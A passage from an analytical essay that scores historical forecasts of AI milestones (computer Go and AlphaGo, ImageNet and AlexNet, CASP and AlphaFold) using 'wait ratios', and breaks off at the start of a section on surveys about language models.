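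8 stones × 4 years per stone = 32 years

That gave 2040, a wait ratio of 4. Hearn found this surprisingly long. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message polling a mailing list of Go programmers for a talk in 2009, he wrote that ten years seemed intuitively reasonable. He realised that his calculation assumed no improvement in the Monte Carlo method, but he thought better algorithms might save only a decade or so. One reader had already replied that much larger computers were available and that better methods would bring the wait closer to ten years.

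In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in Go programs' playing strength and projected that they would overtake the best humans in four years. It took five, a wait ratio of 4 / 5 = 0.8. Like Levy's trend line in chess, his projection reflected gains from every source.

A rough version of the same sum takes only two results. Handtalk was at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997. Zen's win over Takemiya in March 2012 puts it at about 5½ dan, since computer-go.info counts a four-stone handicap as worth 3½. That is 10½ grades in 14¼ years, or 0.74 a year. The remaining gap to a 9-dan professional was 3½ grades, and

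3.5 / 0.74 = 4.7 years

which points to the end of 2016. As in chess, the closeness of the date is partly luck. Single games say little, the programs ran on very different machines, and Zen's own recent pace of two grades a year would have given a date around the end of 2013. All the same, the public results pointed to the 2010s.

Go players who watched these results also forecast well over short periods. In a mid-2011 forum poll in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 19 of 30 voters predicted that a program would hold 6 dan on KGS in less than a year. A program had reached 6 dan by March 2012. That month, one player recalled in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that many had once expected programs to get into the dan grades and then stall.

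### The show of hands in 2012

Three months later, in June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. About 33 winners of its Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were due to attend. During a panel discussion, Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle, was the first panelist asked when computers would beat people at Go.

Thompson replied that at a world computer chess championship in about 1980, someone had asked the participants when a computer would beat the world champion, and everyone except him had been far too optimistic. He then gave a very pessimistic opinion about Go.

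The questioner next asked for a show of hands on how long it would take, counting down by decades from 90 years. Some people raised their hands at the longer waits, others at 50 years, and a fair number at ten. Only one man raised his hand for less than ten years, and the audience laughed. He said that Go was a human problem as well as a logical one, and that progress in areas such as analysing facial expressions made him believe it would be solved. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

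People who tell this story usually treat it as a failure by the best computer scientists in the world. One argument is that blind guessing among ten options would have put about a tenth of the audience in the right one, so the experts did worse than chance. There are several objections to reading it this way:

- The question was ambiguous. "Ten years" could mean within ten years or about ten years from now. Someone who expected five might have raised a hand at "ten years" and seen no reason to raise it again.
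- Many people never raised a hand. They may have thought a computer would never win, or they may not have wanted to guess.
- Thompson's story anchored the vote. He was the most relevant authority in the room, and he had just told everyone that people who expected quick progress had been wrong.
- Counting down from a distant date may itself have pushed answers later, and laughter is a poor way to encourage minority opinions.

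These objections rule out any precise figure for what the audience believed. Some pessimism remains, since even people who meant "about ten years" overestimated the wait by a factor of 2.5. Most of those present were outsiders on this question, eminent in other parts of computing, so the vote is poor evidence of what Go programmers thought.

Thompson's story was also incomplete. In 1980 he had himself predicted that a computer would beat the chess champion by 2011, which was 14 years too late. The optimists he warned about may have been wrong by more, but he had made the opposite mistake of expecting progress to be too slow. The man who raised his hand was right for a reason that had little to do with Go, so he isn't much of a model for forecasters either.

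### Coulom's ten years and the neural networks

After AlphaGo, reporters most often quoted the forecast of Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone and helped invent Monte Carlo tree search. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Alan Levinovitz, who covered the event for *Wired*, asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz wrote in *The Mystery of Go* (2014) that even this might prove too optimistic. Coulom forecast a wait of ten years and the actual wait was two, so the wait ratio is 10 / 2 = 5.

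Coulom had some reason to be cautious. Programs needed a four-stone handicap to beat Takemiya in 2012 and another veteran champion, Yoshio Ishida, in 2013, and they still needed four stones in 2014. Schaeffer and colleagues also noted that progress had slowed. Adding two years without progress to the earlier calculation lowers the average rate to 0.65 grades a year and moves the crossover to 2019, five years before Coulom's date.

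A physicist's blog reprinted part of the article, and a reader asked in the comments whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go, which is roughly how AlphaGo would work. The reader predicted that the approach would not match the best existing programs, but said he would be interested to see where it failed.

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal weights. Researchers had little success training small ones to predict expert moves. One from 2008 guessed the expert's move 34.6% of the time, which was not enough to play at any reasonable level. Much larger networks then greatly improved image recognition, and a Go position can be treated as an image. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* and a DeepMind paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional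 Neural Networks*, appeared within days of each other. DeepMind's network predicted 55% of expert moves and could play respectably without any search.

AlphaGo added search to networks of this kind. Its policy network proposed a few likely moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250. DeepMind first trained it on human games and then improved it through self-play. A value network, trained on 30 million games of self-play, estimated who was winning from a position. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* call it the first strong evaluation function for Go, something people had previously thought impossible. The two networks addressed the two obstacles that people had named since the 1990s.

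Coulom spoke nine months before the December 2014 papers, so it is unfair to quote him as if he had known about them. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, was asked at a conference in 2015, after the papers had appeared, how long it would take for a program to become superhuman at Go. He said five years at most. He was giving an upper limit rather than a best guess, and a program became superhuman well before the five years were up.

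### Backing the human in early 2016

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Experts therefore had a rare chance to forecast a milestone with a known date, using recent evidence.

Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected several predictions. Schaeffer said he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and pointed out that eight years had passed between the first regular computer wins over chess grandmasters and Kasparov's defeat. But he thought AlphaGo could beat the very best players "within a year or two". Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, first assumed that the challengers had no idea how strong Lee Sedol was. After hearing more about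 the program, she gave each side a 50% chance, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. Lee Sedol said he was confident of winning "at least this time".

AI researchers outside DeepMind were more careful. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Conn (2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*) that he could not confidently predict that humans would stay ahead much longer. Bart Selman, another senior researcher, thought superhuman play was probably within reach.

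The players and Schaeffer had studied the October version of AlphaGo. By March DeepMind had raised the program's rating from 3,144 to 3,739, and the new version could give the old one a three-stone handicap. Only DeepMind's staff knew how quickly it was improving. David Silver, who led the project, said his team would be very disappointed to lose. AlphaGo won four games to one.

The table compares the dated forecasts with that match and with a stricter date of 2017. Grace prefers the later date in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Schaeffer's ratios use months because his forecast came so close to the event.

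| Forecaster | Kind of forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted year | Wait ratio to 2016 | Wait ratio to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | outsider | 1997 | 2097 or later | 5.3 or more | 5.0 or more |
| Hsu | builder | 2007 | by 2017 | up to 1.1 | up to 1.0 |
| Hearn's hardware sum | outsider, computer scientist | 2008 | 2040 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Hearn's intuition | outsider, computer scientist | 2008 | 2018 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
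| Yamashita's trend | builder | 2011 | 2015 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Most hands raised at the centenary | mainly outsiders | 2012 | about 2022 or later | 2.5 or more | 2.0 or more |
| Coulom | builder | 2014 | 2024 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Bowling | builder of poker programs | 2015 | by 2020 | up to 5.0 | up to 2.5 |
| Schaeffer | builder | January 2016 | 2017 or 2018 | 8 to 16 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

Schaeffer was wrong about one match, but he correctly predicted that computers would soon surpass the best human players. Measured against the 2017 date, his forecast is among the best in the table.

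### Was the surprise overstated?

Google wrote in its announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), that experts had predicted the win would take at least another ten years. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described it in their scientific paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected that nobody had carefully surveyed expert opinion on Go, so these statements rested on a few quotations. He and others had said on Twitter before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic. He cited Yamashita and Bowling, and a gathering of game AI experts who had generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. He also argued that the older trend came from small teams with modest hardware, so a jump was predictable once a large company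 spent heavily on the problem. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

His point about the missing survey is sound, but it applies to his own evidence too. A handful of tweets, one conversation and one extrapolation don't show what most experts believed. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the match with Fan Hui, said that players had generally expected to wait another ten years or so. Jon Diamond, the association's president, had expected five to ten. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn that her field had not expected it so soon. All three spoke after the event and may have overstated their surprise, but nobody in the press coverage recalled the field expecting the result so soon.

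Brundage was right that other programs were improving with neural networks. Facebook's *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reported that a network combined with Monte Carlo search held a steady 5 dan on the KGS server. But Zen and Crazy Stone had already been at about that strength for several years, so combining the two methods was evidently not enough to reach AlphaGo's strength.

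The hardware argument can be checked against DeepMind's own tests. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, the chips that run neural networks quickly. At a computer tournament in November 2014, by contrast, the programs had run on two-core laptops. DeepMind also measured AlphaGo on less equipment:

| Version | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
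|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 8 | 2,890 |
| Large cluster | 176 | 3,140 |

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against other programs. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 points, or 960 if it had lost one more game. Running on a cluster added only 250 points, so most of the lead did not depend on the cluster. It did depend on having several graphics processors, since AlphaGo with only one was 700 points weaker and perhaps only 300 ahead of the other programs. Training also took about a month on 50 graphics processors, which was beyond most hobbyists. The paper has 20 authors, while many earlier programs were written by one person or a small team.

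Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, took the opposite view from Brundage. On the day of the announcement, he said the result broke the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. He attributed this claim to the paper, but the paper's phrase was about what people had expected, whereas the trend has to be measured.

The earlier sum put programs at about 5½ dan in March 2014, improving by 0.65 grades a year, which would have taken them to about 6.8 dan by March 2016. AlphaGo was then at least as strong as a 9-dan professional. Its 4–1 score suggests a lead over Lee Sedol of about 240 points, or a little over one stone, since three stones separated two versions of AlphaGo that were about 600 points apart. So it stood somewhere between 9 and 10.2 dan, and the size of the jump was between

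(9 − 6.8) / 0.65 = 3.4 years and (10.2 − 6.8) / 0.65 = 5.2 years

That is a clear acceleration, but only about half the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Games between programs give a larger figure. At 200 points a stone, the cluster's lead of about 1,300 points over its rivals in October 2015 comes to six and a half stones, or ten years of progress, and the March version was three stones stronger still. But if its rivals, at 5½ dan, had been six and a half stones behind, AlphaGo would have been at 12 dan in October and would hardly have lost two of its five informal fast games against Fan Hui that month. The forecasts were about beating people, so results against people are the better measure, and those results support Brundage's "few years".

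His other claim, that people should have expected the jump, is harder to accept, because forecasters would have had to know in advance that a large company would make the effort. One commenter on the physicist's blog came close in May 2014. He guessed ten more years, but said it was hard to predict because the budget for Go research was so small. DeepMind began its project around that time. Coulom was asked when a machine would win, and the question didn't specify how much anyone would spend on building it.

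## Image recognition and protein structure: forecasts in fields that held regular contests

Forecasters of computer Go had to infer a trend from exhibition games and handicaps. Researchers in image recognition and protein structure prediction had better data, because both fields held regular contests in which every team worked on the same unseen test cases and the organisers published the scores. An insider could plot the best result from each contest and extend the line. In both fields, this predicted the established teams' results fairly well but failed when a newcomer with a different method finished far ahead of them.

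### ImageNet before and after 2012

ImageNet is a collection of hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and its answer counted as wrong only if all five were. The winning program mislabelled 28.2% of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, built by a University of Toronto team under Geoffrey Hinton, mislabelled 16.4%. Without AlexNet, the best error rate would have stayed at 25% or more for a third year, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

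AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which processes a picture in layers. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges between light and dark areas. Later layers combine these into more complex features, and the last layer uses them to classify the picture, for example as a dog. The network learned its features from labelled examples, whereas most rival programs relied on features that researchers had designed.

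AI Impacts applied its discontinuity method to this result. The yearly gain before AlexNet was 2.4 points and AlexNet gained 9.4 in a year, so its lead over the old trend was

(9.4 − 2.4) / 2.4 = 2.9 years

But error rates rarely fall in a straight line, since going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation using the logarithm of the error rate, where equal steps are equal proportional cuts, and the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of pictures a program labels for each mistake.

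| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.9 |
| Log (base 2) of 1 / error rate | 1.826 | 1.955 | 2.608 | 4.1 |
| Pictures per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 5.7 |

Rounded, these are the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports, all short of a moderate discontinuity.

Two earlier contests are very weak evidence for a trend, though, because they give only one yearly change. That can't show whether the curve was straight or how much luck affected the winning score. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled 26.8% of the pictures instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 6 years ahead of the trend by raw error rate and 12 by its reciprocal. At 24.8%, it would have been 1.5 and 3 years ahead. A change of one percentage point in the 2011 error rate is therefore enough to decide whether AlexNet counts as a discontinuity, and AI Impacts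 calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

Whatever its exact shape, the curve gave little warning. Anyone who extended it at the end of 2011 would have expected an error rate of 23% to 24% in 2012, and 16.4% some time between 2015 and 2018. The 16.4% result came after one year instead of four to seven, so the wait ratio is between 4 and 7. The same forecast was slightly too optimistic about the other teams, none of which got below 25% that year.

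Progress stayed fast after the break. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, estimates that programs took more than 14 years from the first attempts to reach the level of a human beginner, in 2012, and only three more to pass people who had practised the task.

### What vision researchers expected

Few researchers wrote down what they expected, but Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student and later head of AI at Tesla, did. His *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) discusses a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, such as birds, cats and dogs. The best program at the time labelled about 80% of the test pictures correctly. Karpathy labelled 400 of them himself and got about 94% right.

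He then predicted that it would be hard to get above 80%, because the 50,000 training pictures were too few to include everything in the test. A bird, for example, could appear at any size, angle or pose. He thought 85% to 90% might be possible, depending on how wrong he was about the shortage of training data. By 2015 the best programs scored 95%, above his own score, and he added a note to the post that his prediction had been "way off". His post gave a ceiling but no date, so it has no wait ratio.

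Karpathy made his second judgement within weeks of AlexNet's victory. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), he described a photograph and asked what a computer would need to know to understand it. Eversberg (2024), revisiting the essay, identifies the scene as President Obama secretly pressing his toe on the scale while an aide weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, recognise Obama, know how a scale works and realise that the aide doesn't know what is happening. Karpathy concluded that the field was "really, really far away".

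The essay's forecast is hard to judge. AlexNet only labelled objects, which is a different task from understanding a joke. General-purpose AI models began explaining visual jokes in 2023, about eleven years later. The essay was too pessimistic if "really, really far" meant several decades, but about right if it meant ten years.

In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), Karpathy said he thought AI with broadly human abilities was still a decade away. He drew on about 15 years of seeing how predictions turned out, and considered the remaining problems solvable but difficult. Levy and Thompson reasoned in much the same way about chess and Go, and it made them too pessimistic. Karpathy's own error in 2011 had also been to expect too little progress.

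Alexei Efros, a vision researcher at Berkeley, made the opposite mistake. In September 2014 he made a bet with his colleague Jitendra Malik about object detection, in which a program has to locate and name each object in a picture. Malik's group had just had great success with R-CNN, a method that proposed regions of a picture that might contain an object and ran a convolutional network on each. The standard detection test, Pascal VOC, had too few labelled pictures to train a large network, so the group first trained the network on ImageNet's labels.

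Efros thought the extra labels were unnecessary. Malik would owe him one gelato if anyone matched R-CNN on Pascal by 23 September 2015 without additional human labels. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches cut from the same picture. They argued that a network could do this well only by learning to recognise objects and their parts.

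Their network beat every other method that used only Pascal's own labels, but it did not match those that also used ImageNet labels. Another group came closer that year with a network trained on unlabelled video, which scored 52%, against 54.4% for its counterpart trained with ImageNet labels. In 2017 the best method without ImageNet labels still trailed by 63.2% to 67.3%, and such methods first overtook the others on this test in late 2019. Efros was right that the labels would become unnecessary, but he predicted a wait of one year and it took five. His wait ratio is therefore 0.2, worse than Simon's for chess.

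### The neural-network minority

The people with the best claim to have foreseen AlexNet kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. One was Yann LeCun, who had built convolutional networks since the 1980s. In *Helping robots see the big picture* he explains why others turned away: "We just did not have the computers that we needed." A network had to process millions of labelled pictures to learn what a typical dog looks like, and even the supercomputers of the 1980s were too slow and had too little memory.

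On this account, the earlier failures came from conditions that were going to change. A forecaster who believed it could have watched for a very large set of labelled pictures and cheap computing power. Both existed by 2010. ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled pictures, and AlexNet trained for about a week on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. Deep neural networks also sharply improved speech recognition in 2011, a year before they did the same for image recognition.

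However, LeCun gave this explanation after the event, and no dated forecast for the ImageNet contest survives from his or Hinton's circle. Believing in a method for twenty years also doesn't mean knowing when it will work. Someone who shared LeCun's view in 1990 and expected success by 2000 would have been as wrong as Simon. Other researchers surely stuck just as firmly to unfashionable methods that never succeeded, but interviewers don't seek them out.

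No dated forecast by an outsider survives either. The contest had been running for only two years and few people outside the field followed it, so it drew no public debate like the one about chess.

Hinton's team was new to the contest but had already worked on image recognition. Alex Krizhevsky, who wrote AlexNet, had helped assemble the CIFAR-10 images on which Karpathy tested himself, so he was both an insider and a builder.

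### A blind test for protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment may take years. Researchers have therefore tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence.

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structure. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the answer. To prevent this, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just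 found or will soon find, but have not published. They send out the sequences and usually give teams three weeks to return predicted shapes. Independent assessors compare these with the real structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position. They count the percentage that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four figures. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is

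(40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 70

A random prediction scores about 20. At about 50 the overall fold is right, above 80 the details start to be right, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

The contest is most revealing on the hard targets, proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. For the others, a team can start from a relative's known structure and adjust it. Even those are harder than they sound, since most CASP targets are more difficult than a random recently solved protein (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*).

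The 1994 predictions for the hard targets were essentially random. After the second round, one organiser told *The New York Times* that the progress was encouraging but a very long way from useful, and an assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Progress largely stopped after the fifth round in 2002 and did not resume until the twelfth in 2016. Lupas and colleagues say some in the field wondered whether a solution would ever come.

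While the scores stayed flat, a related measure had begun to improve. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, because a change in one often has to be balanced by a change in the other. For example, if a negatively charged amino acid sits beside a positively charged one and the first turns positive, evolution favours a switch to negative in the second. A program can therefore guess which parts of the chain touch by comparing a protein with its relatives in other species.

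For years, programs' guesses about which parts of a protein touch were right only about a fifth of the time. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also appear to be linked, and the programs could not tell these indirect links from real contacts. From around 2010, researchers largely solved this problem with statistical methods that consider all the pairs at once. Deep neural networks then improved the guesses further. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' overview of the 2018 round, gives the share of correct contacts for recent rounds. The table sets these shares beside the best scores on hard targets. The 2006 score comes from a laboratory paper, *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions*, and the others come from the contest's assessors and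 organisers. All are approximate, because people average the results in different ways.

| Year | Round | Correct contacts | Best score on hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1 | | about 20 |
| 2006 | 7 | about 20% | about 35 |
| 2012 | 10 | 21% | little change |
| 2016 | 12 | 47% | about 40 |
| 2018 | 13 | 70% | just over 60 |
| 2020 | 14 | | about 85 |

By 2016, predictions of which amino acids sit close together in a folded protein had more than doubled in accuracy, but the best predictions of the protein's whole shape were still poor. A specialist who followed both measures had good reason to expect the shape predictions to improve next.

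### AlphaFold's first entry

In 2018, specialists expected progress, but from someone in their own field. A few weeks before the results, Jinbo Xu, an academic whose group had pioneered the use of deep learning to predict which amino acids touch, published a method that predicted the distance between them. Some participants were saying that Xu would win.

DeepMind won on its first entry. Its program AlphaFold also predicted distances, but it gave a probability for each of a range of possible distances. It converted these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest when the protein's shape best fitted the predictions, then adjusted the shape step by step to minimize it.

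Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard, had entered a program of his own and came away describing a sense of "existential angst" among the academics. His long post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* appeared within days, and it has the best forecasts that anyone in the field published. He calculated that the average score on hard targets had risen 1.8 times as much as in a typical recent round. Since rounds are two years apart, that puts AlphaFold

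(1.8 − 1) × 2 = 1.6 years

ahead of the trend. He warned that this compared the result only with the rounds from 2012 to 2016. The ten years before that were almost flat, and a trend that includes them would make the jump look like decades of progress, the same difficulty that AlexNet's two-year record raises.

He also thought secrecy was partly responsible for the surprise. Teams kept their methods to themselves until each round ended, so they shared what they knew only every two years. Xu had better distance predictions, and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had better software for folding the chain. He thought together they might have rivalled AlphaFold.

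AlQuraishi's main forecast was that, if the faster trend continued, predicting the general shape of proteins might be solved in two more rounds, or four years, with an average score of about 85. He saw no real reason to assume the trend would continue without new ideas. New protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, and he suspected that many people had left the meeting too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field could happen only once. He thought predicting a protein's shape from a single sequence, without related sequences to compare, might take 20 years.

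Two other writers passed on versions of his estimate. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018), a blog post based on his figures, noted that scores had risen from 40 to about 58, leaving room for only about two more gains of that size before 100. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) repeated the figure of about four years. Neither is an independent forecast, and no dated forecast survives from an outsider who worked without an insider's numbers.

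The organisers avoided giving dates. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the new methods essentially solved prediction of the overall fold when enough related sequences were known. For the next round, they said only that it would be interesting to see how much further the methods could improve.

### Did 2018 warn of 2020?

In 2020 DeepMind returned with AlphaFold2, which had a median score of 92.4 across all its targets. The contest ranks teams by adding up how far each stood above the average, and on that measure AlphaFold2 scored 244.0 points and the runner-up 92.1 (*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*). Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, write that nobody was prepared for this result.

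The assessors had found out a few months early. At an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew the team only as group 427, one of them said the team was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas's group had an unusually good test, because it had held X-ray data on a membrane protein for almost ten years without being able to work out the structure. With AlphaFold2's models, it solved the structure readily.

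Others had made plans that showed what they expected, which is better evidence than a remark to a journalist. A doctoral student in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, who wrote a detailed account, *CASP14*, in the days after the result, had chosen structure prediction as a thesis subject on the assumption that a solution was several years of work away. The student now thought a change of topic might be necessary.

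People on Twitter had praised AlQuraishi for predicting the result, but he wrote in his second post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, that he "most certainly had not". He had expected methods to predict general shapes by 2022, and had privately thought that accurate detail on most proteins would take until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80, because he assumed it had repeated what it did in 2018.

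That guess is close to what a simple extrapolation gives. According to AlQuraishi's first post, the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as the one AlphaFold brought in 2018, but it attracted hardly any headlines. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, contest assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro also described two huge transformations in a row. Under AI Impacts' rule, two such gains are enough to accept the faster trend. Adding another 18 points to 58 gives 76 for hard targets in 2020, and the actual figure was about 85.

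The 2018 result gave reason to expect a large improvement in 2020, but not predictions that would rival experiments. AlQuraishi's estimate of four years was cautious given that result. On the 100-point scale, the difference between 76 and 85 separates a roughly correct shape from one with most of the details right.

Many insiders also believed there was a barrier at that point. In 2008 the CASP organisers added a separate contest for refining rough predictions, because they assumed that data-based methods would reach a limit and only simulating the physics could give atomic accuracy. AlQuraishi says he might have agreed with them. In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the assumption seems to have been wrong. None of the physics-based refinements came near what AlphaFold2 produced directly. Karpathy made a similar mistake about the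 shortage of training pictures, taking a real limit of existing methods for a limit of the problem.

AlQuraishi's forecasts were much more accurate for the rest of the field. He had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, which he says would have been about right for the next best group. He had also predicted that academics would soon catch up with the first AlphaFold, because about half its advantage came from simple ideas they could copy. By 2020 several groups had passed the first AlphaFold, and other teams' fully automatic programs were about as good as the best entries of 2018. His error was almost entirely about one team. The ImageNet curve was similarly wrong about AlexNet but roughly right about the other entrants.

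### How much of the problem was solved

The contest's organisers said the 2020 result solved the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins. Not everyone agreed, and how good the earlier forecasts look depends on whether it did.

Part of the dispute was over the word "folding". AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into it. The Oxford student objected that press reports had confused the two and that AlphaFold2 had solved only structure prediction. AlQuraishi made the same distinction, and said that the folding process might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve. There were also doubts about coverage. AlphaFold2 needed a set of related sequences, predicted proteins one at a time, and learned from an archive biased towards proteins that are easy to crystallise. IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, an article for crystallographers, accepted that the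 advance was dramatic but questioned what exactly it was, and noted that the claim of near-experimental accuracy applied to about two-thirds of the targets.

AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" by distinguishing scientific problems from engineering ones. With an engineering problem, competent people know what has to be done and only wonder whether they have the resources to do it. With a scientific problem, they don't know the path, so it may take a year or a century. He thought AlphaFold2 had turned most of the remaining difficulties, including complexes of several proteins, from scientific problems into engineering ones. He explained his own failed forecast the same way. He had thought he understood the problem well, but he could not have estimated the wait when nobody knew the path.

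Later results mostly support him. AlphaFold2 predicted many complexes accurately, and the 2022 contest confirmed this, though *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* lists predicting how antibodies bind to their targets as a remaining difficulty. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold2.

Scoring forecasts by numbers is safer than scoring them by the word "solved". According to the organisers' 2019 account, predicting a protein's overall fold was essentially solved in 2018. In 2020, predictions reached the average score of 85 that AlQuraishi named and were accurate in detail for most single proteins.

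### Making a breakthrough and foreseeing one

The table gives the forecasts that have dates. Two rows are calculations that anyone could have made from the published scores, but nobody is known to have published those calculations at the time. The CASP calculation uses the average gain from 2012 to 2016, about 5 points a year, which AlQuraishi's figures imply.

| Forecast | Source | Year made | Predicted year | Actual year | Wait ratio |
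|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4% error on ImageNet | extended curve | 2011 | 2015 to 2018 | 2012 | 4 to 7 |
| Detection without extra labels | Efros, builder | 2014 | 2015 | 2019 | 0.2 |
| Score of 85 on hard proteins | extended curve | 2016 | 2025 | 2020 | 2.3 |
| Score of 85 on hard proteins | AlQuraishi, builder | 2018 | 2022 | 2020 | 2.0 |
| Accurate detail on most proteins | AlQuraishi, builder, as he recalled it in 2020 | 2018 | late 2020s | 2020 | about 5 |

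The popular account of AlphaFold, in which outsiders saw what the experts had missed, fits DeepMind as a company but not its whole team. AlQuraishi called the company "a complete outsider to the field" and compared its victory with a drug company suddenly winning ImageNet. He put the team at about ten people, mainly but not only experts in machine learning. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, the account of DeepMind's 2018 entry by Senior, Evans and colleagues, lists as a co-author David Jones, an academic who had published influential methods for predicting protein structure since 1992.

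DeepMind also relied heavily on insiders' work. Academics came up with the idea of inferring contacts from related sequences, and they produced most of the archive of about 170,000 known structures from which AlphaFold2 learned. DeepMind added a large group working on one goal, strong engineering and far more computing power. The Oxford student estimated that DeepMind had about a hundred times as much computing power as the leading academic groups, which had trained their models on around four graphics processors.

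No dated prediction survives from DeepMind's staff for either contest they won, or from the Toronto team that won in 2012. Their decision to enter shows that they thought success was likely enough to justify the effort. That could mean a chance of one in ten, since a company can pursue several such projects and become famous for the one that works.

AlQuraishi was right about the method for predicting protein structure, but his forecast of the breakthrough was years too late. Before 2018 he had built a program that went from sequence to finished shape in a single network, so training could adjust every part to improve the final result. Established researchers had resisted the idea, and his program did badly in the 2018 contest. AlphaFold2 also worked as a single network, and Lupas and colleagues count this among the important reasons for its success. A researcher who wants to build something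 that works needs to be right about one approach and have the means to pursue it, but forecasting the date also requires judging what every other team might do, including teams that haven't entered yet.

That second judgement may be possible to make. AlQuraishi observed after the 2020 contest that DeepMind preferred problems with a clear objective, a public scoreboard, plenty of data and machine learning as the main difficulty. By 2018 protein structure prediction met all four conditions, and people without expert knowledge of proteins could check them. He made the list in hindsight, but an outsider could have written it after AlphaGo.

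## Language models: forecasts collected as probabilities, 2016 to 2026

Forecasts about chess, Go and protein programs survive mainly in interviews, forum threads and blog posts, and nobody knows how typical they were. A survey that asks a chosen group the same questions and records the answers as probabilities gives a fairer picture. Researchers had surveyed AI experts before 2016, but a large survey that year asked about many specific milestones that respondents expected within ten years, so others could soon check the answers. Later panels asked insiders and outsiders the same questions, which allows a direct comparison. Many of the questions were about language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. As companies made these models larger, they became able to write essays and code and to solve mathematical problems.

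### From question to score

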